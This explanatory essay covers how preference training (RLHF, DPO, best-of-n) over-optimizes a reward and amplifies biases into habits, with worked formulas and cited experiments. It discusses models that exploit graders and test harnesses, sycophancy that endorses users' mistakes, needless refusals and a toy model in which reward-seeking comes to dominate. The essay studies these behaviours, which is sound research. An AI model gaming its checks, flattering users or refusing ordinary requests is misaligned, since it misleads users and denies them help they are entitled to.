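# Behavioural signs that a language model's preference training was pushed too hard

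## Preference training and the point at which more of it hurts

Preference training is the stage of building a chat assistant in which a language model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to make chatbots pleasant to use. But according to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, people labelled many model releases "too much RLHF", especially in 2023, when several prominent models refused harmless questions because of a single word like "kill". Critics have since also blamed too much RLHF for long answers, flattery, hedging and sameness.

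Critics who say that developers pushed a model's preference training too far are claiming that the training caused the faults they see in its answers. Testing that claim requires some idea of what "too far" means and why training that rewards better answers would produce worse ones.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start with a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes it as a network that has processed a very large amount of text and learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may or may not produce an answer. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate those responses.

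Preference training usually builds on earlier training. The model produces pairs of answers, a person or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and training shifts the model towards the preferred answers. Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) needs no such judge, because a program can check whether, for example, a sum is right or code passes its tests.

The order of these stages varies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, follows an open recipe called Tülu 3, which runs SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that puts preference training last, after SFT and six rounds of other reinforcement learning. They wanted to train the model against a learned score for as short a time as possible, because such a score is easier to game than a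 unit test. Their run also gives a reason to doubt that long answers are a sign of preference training. The answers had already grown longer during SFT and the automatically scored stages, "without a commensurate increase in usefulness", and the team used preference training with a length penalty to curb this.

### Turning judgments into a score

A pile of pairwise judgments is an inconvenient thing to train on, so developers usually convert it into a score. The standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

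P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the reward, for each answer. A formula converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one is preferred over the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Developers fit the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over two public datasets, the preferred answers averaged 17.06 in the first and −4.23 in the second, and they warn against using these averages to rank the datasets.

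With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to train the language model to score as high as it can. Developers usually add a brake. They take the model as it stood just before preference training, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. The quantity to maximize is then

average reward − (1/t) × K.

Here K is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers drawn from the trained model, where π stands for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. At K = 2 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is about seven times as probable under that model as it was under the reference. The number t is the tilt strength, and it gets its name from the exact solution of the problem, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in this form (with 1/β in place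 of t):

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(t × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The ideal trained model is the old model with its probabilities reweighted to favour higher-reward responses, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. How much more common a given habit becomes depends on its covariance with reward.

If a reference model gives answers A and B equally often and the reward model scores A one point higher, the ideal trained model gives A 73% of the time at t = 1 and 95% at t = 3. At t = 10, it almost never gives B.

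The notation is easy to misread because "beta" has two meanings. In much of the literature it means 1/t, so a small beta means a strong tilt, and a beta of 0.1 is a tilt of 10. In some papers it means t itself.

### Two ways around reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning approaches the tilted model step by step: sample answers, score them, make the high scorers more likely, repeat. Best-of-n sampling gets a similar effect without training the language model at all. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers is

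K = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that this is an upper bound on K and not always its exact value. It's easy to see why. If the reference model always gives the same answer to some prompt, picking the best of a thousand copies changes nothing, and the true K is zero.

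Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its inventors noticed that the tilting formula also runs backwards: if the trained model is the reference model tilted by reward, then the reward of an answer is (1/t) × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

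loss = −log σ( (1/t) × { log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] } ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts it, this trains a model on preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. The same paper left open how over-optimization would show up in such a method, and whether a slight late drop in one of its own plots was a case of it.

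### Three things "pushed hard" can mean

"Pushed too hard" may mean that a model's training used a high tilt strength, a large K, or a long run. Any one of these can occur without the others more easily than one would expect.

Tilt strength, t, is a setting, and the K that results from it depends on other things too. In the example with answers A and B, raising t from 3 to 10 raises K only from 0.50 to 0.69 nats, and no tilt can raise it past 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) because there are only two answers. The effect of t also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling t. In real training, the same setting produces different values of K in different models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes under identical settings and found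 that the smallest ended at much higher K than the others.

The number of training steps is distinct from both t and K. A developer can drop the brake, which makes t formally infinite, and still end with a small K by stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no brake, but levels off when the brake is strong enough. The paper also notes that K is a crude measure even of change that matters. A model can drift in directions unrelated to reward, which raises K to no effect, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while raising K only slightly.

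### Over-optimization

The same 2022 paper supplied the standard picture of what happens when optimization goes on too long. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and examined both the proxy and gold scores.

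The proxy score, which comes from the reward model, kept climbing, while the gold score, which measures the quality the reward model is meant to capture, rose, flattened and then fell. Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises but quality declines.

One sample question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the model, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, its top choice was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however, and the clean pattern appears only in averages over many questions. In this example, the top choice out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

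For those averages Gao and colleagues fitted two curves. With d = √K, and with the reference model's average gold reward set to zero, they found

gold reward = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

gold reward = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a measures how quickly optimization raises the gold reward at the start, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Differentiating the curves gives their peaks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the K. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d, and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's K. The table uses illustrative round numbers, not fitted values.

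| Method | a | b | K at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | K at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

In both pairs of rows, the proxy improves by a fifth. The K at which the peak occurs increases by about half for best-of-n and nearly triples for reinforcement learning. So even someone who knew a model's K exactly would need to know b fairly accurately to tell which side of the peak the model was on.

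The best-of-n form is better supported than the reinforcement learning form. The researchers chose it on data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning form has infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small K, but they chose it over simpler alternatives because it fitted and extrapolated better. As the proxies got larger, b decreased smoothly. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same K, though these were the only two sizes tested.

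Independent noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, but the gold reward would still rise by half a point, on average, for each point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the reward model's behaviour on answers unlike any it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy can continue to favour longer answers at lengths where they are no longer better. They report seeing this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers when short ones were wanted.

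### The brake that did not help

The penalty on K is supposed to be the main protection against over-optimization. In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied this penalty and found that, at any given K, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early, because it limited how far the model moved along the curve of gold score against K without changing the curve.

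In the 2022 experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores was, if anything, larger with a KL penalty, whereas the RLHF Book says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence. The researchers warned that their finding could be especially sensitive to training settings, so it may not hold generally. Still, a developer's report of a strong KL penalty is weak evidence that the resulting model is not over-optimized.

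### Over-optimization and overfitting

The RLHF Book distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on but badly on new examples of the same task. Over-optimization makes a model better at getting a high reward even on new prompts, but the reward was the wrong thing to measure. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of over-optimization, in which the faulty proxy is the score on a finite sample.

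The book describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a language model against one and scored the results with both. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This test catches errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it would miss a preference that the judges showed in both halves, because both reward models would have learned it. If the judges consistently like flattery a bit too much, both scores can rise while the answers get worse.

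The 2022 setup has a limitation of the same kind, which the paper describes as its main one. The experiment measured the gap between a proxy and its judge, and the judge was right by definition. It did not measure the gap between what judges pick and what people want, which may well be the source of several habits that users complain about.

### The same hump without a reward model

Too much DPO training can also make a model worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related losses on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tried seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's summaries beat ones written by people. As K, the KL divergence from the starting model, increased, the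 win rate rose and then fell.

Many of the strongly tilted runs did best after a quarter of the data and then declined. No example had been repeated by that point, so memorization by repetition is a poor explanation. The paper's explanation is that preference pairs constrain the model too little. If there are three possible answers and two judges disagree about the first two, a model can minimize the DPO loss by splitting its probability evenly between those two, or by putting all of it on the third, which nobody judged. With real text, almost every possible answer is unjudged.

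Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well, so I don't think the result is much evidence for the logarithmic term. The hump was also not universal, since the largest model trained with IPO, a related loss, showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the trade-off between K and win rate, but did not remove the hump and may have made it worse, so verbosity can't be the only thing that DPO over-optimizes. They also measured how much of the change in an answer's probability its length alone could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and in runs with a smaller K budget. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small K budget relies on the simplest feature available.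 These results measure how much length explains, not how long the answers were, but they are evidence against inferring heavy optimization from a strong dependence on length.

### How much optimization the data can bear

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Treat training as a selection problem in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve, and the only information about those rewards comes from M pairwise comparisons. The gain over the reference model then grows roughly as

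√min(log M, K).

This formula sets two separate limits on how much a model can improve. The first is K, the distance it may move from the reference, which caps the gain however good the model's information is. The second is M, the number of comparisons, which caps how good an answer the data can identify, however large K is. Once K passes roughly log M, the data can't guide further optimization. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

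To test the part about data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the square-root result, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but it is more modest for this exact form. The theory also sets a ceiling on gains but doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, with no reinforcement learning and no human judges.

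### Why no value of K marks the limit

Together, these results show that whether training is "too hard" depends on the reward as well as the amount of optimization. The same K can be conservative for a large proxy trained on plenty of data and far too high for a small one. The limit also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning uses far more K than best-of-n for a comparable result; Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the book, estimates about ten times as much. Retraining the reward model on fresh data during optimization moves the limit too. With k rounds of retraining, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies, under simplifying assumptions they state, that the peak moves to k² times the original K.

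Preference training can also do harm without much optimization, as Amazon's recipe shows. Chang and colleagues tried three sources of prompts for their preference stage. When they used prompts that were hard for their reward model to score, the reward rose only slowly, but the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. For the run they shipped, they used simpler prompts and took the checkpoint from iteration 29. Win rates rose from 83% to 89% on a set of hard open-ended prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, while the other abilities they monitored barely moved. Someone who knew only how far the reward had risen in each run could easily have misjudged which one did the damage.

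Automatic checks don't eliminate the problem, because a checker that tests the wrong thing is also a proxy. Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

### The catalogue of symptoms

All of these experiments had access to something an ordinary user lacks: the reward model, the reference model, or at least a series of checkpoints. A user has the answers. The RLHF Book lists the signs of over-optimization that people came to recognize in the answers of early chat models:

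- stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model..." and "Certainly!..."
- uninformative answers, through repetition, hedging and the like
- pandering to the user, which covers self-doubt, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and excessive apology
- misaligned behaviour such as needless refusals

Elsewhere, the same chapter adds verbosity and rigidity to its list of signs, and says they can appear even when nobody can measure any exploitation of the reward. The list does not include loss of variety, another common complaint.

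The list summarises a practitioner's experience, and Lambert does not claim that each item has a known cause. He blames the refusals largely on developers' caution. He calls it an open question which training errors produce which failures, and suggests three candidates. The reward model may be unable to represent what people prefer, it may have overfitted the judgments it was trained on, or the language model may have trained too hard against it, which is the only one of the three that is literally "too much RLHF".

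## How a bias in the reward becomes a habit of the model

The tilting formula gives the change in the probability of a single answer. Many different answers can share a symptom such as flattery, so we need the change in their combined probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out for an ideally trained model. The same mathematics applies to any habit that one can recognize in an answer.

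### The covariance rule

For a given prompt, let g(y) be 1 if answer y shows the symptom and 0 otherwise. The average of g over a model's answers is the share that show the symptom. E₀ denotes an average over the reference model's answers, and w(y) = exp(t × r(y)) is the weight that training gives to answer y.

1. The ideal trained model gives y the probability π₀(y) × w(y) / E₀[w]. (The constant Z in the tilting formula is just the average weight.)
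2. The trained model's share of symptomatic answers is therefore E₀[g × w] / E₀[w].
3. Subtracting the reference model's share, E₀[g], leaves (E₀[g × w] − E₀[g] × E₀[w]) / E₀[w].
4. The top of that fraction is the definition of a covariance, so

change in share = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w].

The average weight is always positive, so the symptom becomes more common if and only if it covaries positively with exp(t × reward) among the reference model's answers. The derivation also holds when g is a quantity, such as the number of words in the answer, instead of a yes-or-no property.

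For a symptom that is either present or absent, the rule has a more convenient form. Let p be the reference model's share of symptomatic answers, m₁ the average weight of those answers, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w].

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the symptom, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

When t is small, exp(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and the rule becomes simpler still:

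change in share ≈ t × Cov₀(g, r) = t × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

The reward gap is the average reward of answers that show the symptom minus the average reward of answers that don't. It measures a correlation, so the gap can be positive even if the reward model doesn't respond to the symptom itself. If flattering answers tend to be longer, and the reward model gives longer answers higher rewards, flattery has a positive gap and will become more common during training.

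### A small bias and a large habit

Suppose the reward depends only on whether the symptom is present, and answers with the symptom score one point higher. Then m₁/m₀ = exp(t × 1), and the log-odds of the symptom rise by t × reward gap. A symptom that appears in 20% of the reference model's answers has odds of 0.25. At t = 1 the odds become 0.68, or a share of about 40%. The share is 65% at t = 2 and 83% at t = 3. The small-t approximation would have given 36%, 52% and 68%, so it is too low at t = 1, and the error grows at t = 2 and t = 3.

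A gap of one point is a strong bias, since it means judges pick the symptomatic answer 73% of the time. But even a mild bias can make the symptom the model's usual behaviour. If judges pick the symptomatic answer 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, yet at t = 10 (a DPO beta of 0.1) the ideal trained model would show the symptom in 65% of its answers, up from the same 20%.

Real rewards depend on many other things. The log-odds result still holds if those other influences are distributed the same way among answers with and without the symptom, because they then raise m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. The result also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning only approximates that solution, and a run that stops early will usually fall short of it.

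### Where the symptom starts

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference model shows the symptom half the time, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Training shifts probability between answers with the symptom and answers without it, so it can't change the rate if the model gives only one kind. With a one-point gap and t = 1, a symptom at 50% rises to 73%, one at 1% to 2.7%, and one at 99% to 99.6%.

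Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident enough to ignore the user's opinion is effectively safe from this kind of amplification. That is true for a moderate tilt but less reassuring for a strong one, since the same 1% symptom reaches 17% at t = 3 and 60% at t = 5. Actual training has a protection that the ideal formula leaves out, because reinforcement learning can directly reward only answers that the model produces. A habit that appears once in 10,000 answers will turn up in about one in 1,250 prompts if the developer samples eight answers per prompt.

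Two models can also go through identical preference training and end up with very different habits if their starting rates, p, differ. Earlier training, including the choice of examples for supervised fine-tuning, sets p.

### How rare answers can reverse the direction

A symptom with a negative reward gap becomes less common at small t. It doesn't have to become less common at larger t, because exp(t × r) grows so quickly with r that a few very high-scoring answers can dominate the average.

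Suppose all answers without the symptom score 0. Of the answers with it, 99% score −1 and the remaining 1% score +3. The reward gap is −0.96, so answers with the symptom score lower on average. Here is how the symptom's share changes, alongside the simpler example from before.

| Tilt strength t | Every symptomatic answer scores 1 point higher | 99% score 1 point lower, 1% score 3 points higher |
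|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 12% |
| 2 | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 83% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the symptom becomes rarer with gentle training but almost universal with hard training, with the crossover at a t of about 1.45. These numbers are illustrative, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and the scores they plotted from real reward models were skewed differently for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user.

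Nor does a reversal need freakish outliers. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the log-odds change by

t × reward gap + (t²/2) × (variance with the symptom − variance without it).

The second term grows with the square of t. So if answers with a symptom score lower on average than answers without it, but their scores vary more, a strong enough tilt will make the symptom more common. The average gap is therefore enough to predict the direction of the change only when the tilt is weak.

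### The same rule for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If ties are rare, y wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. So best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n × U(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and the same steps as before give

change in share = n × Cov₀(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

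This formula uses only the ranking of the answers, so doubling every reward has no effect, unlike in preference training. If the reward depended only on the symptom, a symptom found in 20% of answers would rise to 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16, whether the reward gap was ten points or a hundredth of a point. In practice, other differences between answers also affect the reward, and they outweigh a tiny gap. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest-ranked answers, so rare high scorers can reverse the direction of the effect here as well.

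### From judgments to a reward gap

Optimization amplifies a gap that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to mixed pairs in the preference data, in which one answer shows the symptom and the other doesn't. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly and data are unlimited, the reward gap equals the log-odds that judges prefer the symptomatic answer, averaged over the mixed pairs.

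Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose judges compare a flattering answer with ten frank ones. They prefer it to each of nine frank answers 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is superb, only 1% of the time. The flattering answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the first nine comparisons each add 0.41 to the sum of the log-odds and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the average is −0.09. A developer who checks preference data for a bias by counting how often the symptomatic answer wins could therefore get the sign of the bias wrong.

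Real judges never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A further theorem in the paper shows that the gap is still positive if the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the fitted model's error in predicting the judges' choices. The theorem doesn't guarantee a positive gap below that margin. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, roughly the log-odds for judges who pick the symptomatic answer 55.5% of the time.

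The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can survive in data that represent both sides of every debate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. The section on sycophancy covers whether human judges favour agreement.

A developer who cannot remove the bias from the data can still stop it from growing. The paper derives the smallest correction that does so, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each symptomatic answer:

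penalty = (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

When every symptomatic answer scores one point higher, the penalty is one point at any t. In the example with rare high scorers, it is zero at t = 1, 0.71 at t = 2 and 1.47 at t = 3, so a penalty tuned for light optimization would be too small for heavier optimization. The method also needs a reliable detector of the symptom, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. If it works as derived, a developer could optimize hard without changing the rate of a symptom.

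### Measuring the gap in real reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and correct it in 64. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models.

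On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer, and it was similar across test sets and reward models. These questions have known answers, so a reward model that favours the mistake on about a third of them is a poor guide to truth. On most prompts, though, the correction scored higher, and there the theory predicts that light optimisation makes a model less sycophantic.

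The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what optimization does. They split the prompts by that sign and applied best-of-n to answers from a model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose for prompts with a positive gap and fell for those with a negative one. They had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, which makes this a fairer test than reusing those answers would have been.

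The theory concerns answers that the reference model gives without being told to agree, whereas the 64 agreeing answers were produced on instruction and may be more blatant than natural ones. The paper also tested the split by sign only with best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it compares the fine-tuned model with a corresponding RLHF model on all prompts together, and the RLHF model was more sycophantic. This can happen even though most gaps pointed the other way, because the size of each change depends on the size of the gap and the starting rate as well as the sign. A minority of prompts can therefore outweigh the majority, particularly if the model rarely agreed with the user on the majority before training.

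### Following a habit through training

The covariance rule compares the start of training with an ideal end. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe each step along the way. If ω(y) is the probability of an answer after one training step divided by its probability before, then the change in a habit over that step is the covariance of ω with the habit, taken over the model's current answers. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads under natural selection. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, but a flattering sentence stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.)

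The step-by-step version, applied to the ideal tilt, explains the reversal in the table. At any t, the symptom grows if it covaries positively with reward among the model's answers at that point. Early on, most symptomatic answers score badly, so the symptom declines. By about t = 0.87, training has made the rare symptomatic answers that score well so much more likely that the covariance turns positive and the symptom starts to grow.

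In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded it only for correct answers and used no preference judgments. Each prompt included a hint giving another person's suggestion, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 512 new questions to measure how far a wrong hint could pull it towards a wrong answer.

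Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. This makes sense if the questions had four options, as in the example prompt, because a hint that is right 25% of the time is then no better than a guess. The experiment used one small model and three repetitions per condition, but the difference was large.

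This result shows a limit of the covariance rule. Shapira and colleagues treat each prompt separately, as if a model could learn the ideal answers to one without affecting its answers to others. Following a wrong hint earns nothing, so their rule predicts that the habit will decline on prompts with wrong hints. The habit grew there because a single network handles every prompt, and what it learned from right hints carried over to wrong ones. The model in the arithmetic experiment also became sycophantic even though the check was correct, whereas Shapira and colleagues write that a biased reward in automatically checked training is best understood as a badly specified check.

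The Price equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033 by the end of training. A close match was to be expected, since the equation is an identity and its inputs included the probabilities after each update. It can attribute a change that has already happened, but Soubki and colleagues say it does not forecast one. In another experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during training on maths problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, then levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. A side effect can therefore reach its full size early in a run, so its size need not reflect how long the run lasted.

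Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare, whereas most earlier discussion was qualitative. The researchers want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the causes of those traits.

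An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that the variety of training tasks is one such pressure. It concerns reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and does that. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. Intuitively, a trick that works on one task is reinforced only by that task, while a general strategy is reinforced by all of them. If the same holds for ordinary habits, one that scores well on every kind of prompt could spread further than its reward advantage on any single prompt would suggest, though this extrapolates from a toy model of a different trait.

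### Rival causes

Strong preference training is only one way for a symptom to become common. Four rival causes apply to every symptom in the catalogue.

The first is imitation. Developers often train models on answers written by another company's model, a practice called distillation, and the student picks up the teacher's habits along with its abilities. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the 2022 over-optimization experiments, discussed this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the conversation, Schulman said that many open models are distilled from Anthropic's Claude and that open-weight models therefore all write like it. If a teacher shows a symptom 83% of the time, a student that copies it can show the symptom at about the same rate with no preference training of its own. The student's answers may then be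 evidence that the teacher was over-optimized, rather than the student.

Training with verifiable rewards can also produce symptoms, such as the sycophancy in the arithmetic experiment. Many current models go through both verifiable-reward and preference training, so either could have caused a habit that grew after supervised fine-tuning.

Sometimes the developer wants the behaviour. A company may write example answers that hedge on medical questions, or tell its judges to prefer answers that refuse risky requests. In the second case, preference training produces the habit through a positive reward gap, and the covariance rule still applies. But the reward measures what the developer intended. Even if users dislike the result, it isn't over-optimization as defined here, because the quality the developer was aiming for has not fallen.

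Finally, the cause may lie outside the trained model. Most deployed assistants receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users usually can't see. Shapira and colleagues used such instructions to get 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to the same question. An operator can likewise make a model more agreeable, cautious or long-winded without changing its parameters. Operators can also put a separate filter between the model and the user that replaces some answers with a stock refusal, so a user can see a needless refusal that the model didn't write.

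## Long answers, heavy formatting and repeated phrases

Length is the easiest symptom to measure because a program can count words. Researchers have traced it from the judges through the reward model to the trained model. By the covariance rule, preference training lengthens answers if longer answers tend to earn higher rewards.

### From a slight preference to a long answer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write both the good and the bad replies. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then optimized a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

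| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

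The WebGPT judges only slightly preferred longer answers, but the scores of the reward model trained on their choices correlated strongly with length. Researchers tracked how confident each reward model was about each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the models learned almost nothing from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs they were confident about, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is a weak cue, but it is easy to learn, so reward models rely on it most when better cues are hard to learn.

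For the last row of the table, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT it rose by 0.02, out of a total gain of 0.82. That figure is less reliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and length still explained all but 15% of the gain.

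### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer hits a target of L tokens. Against the model before PPO, the models trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The models trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

Language models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and such judges may themselves favour length. But training for length evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty led the length-trained model to lengthen its answers with description, because repetitive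 text would have strayed too far from the reference model. Without the penalty, its win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

In these 2023 experiments, most of the measured benefit of learning from preferences could be obtained without any preference data. A higher win rate was therefore poor evidence that a model had learned what people wanted, although longer answers can still be useful.

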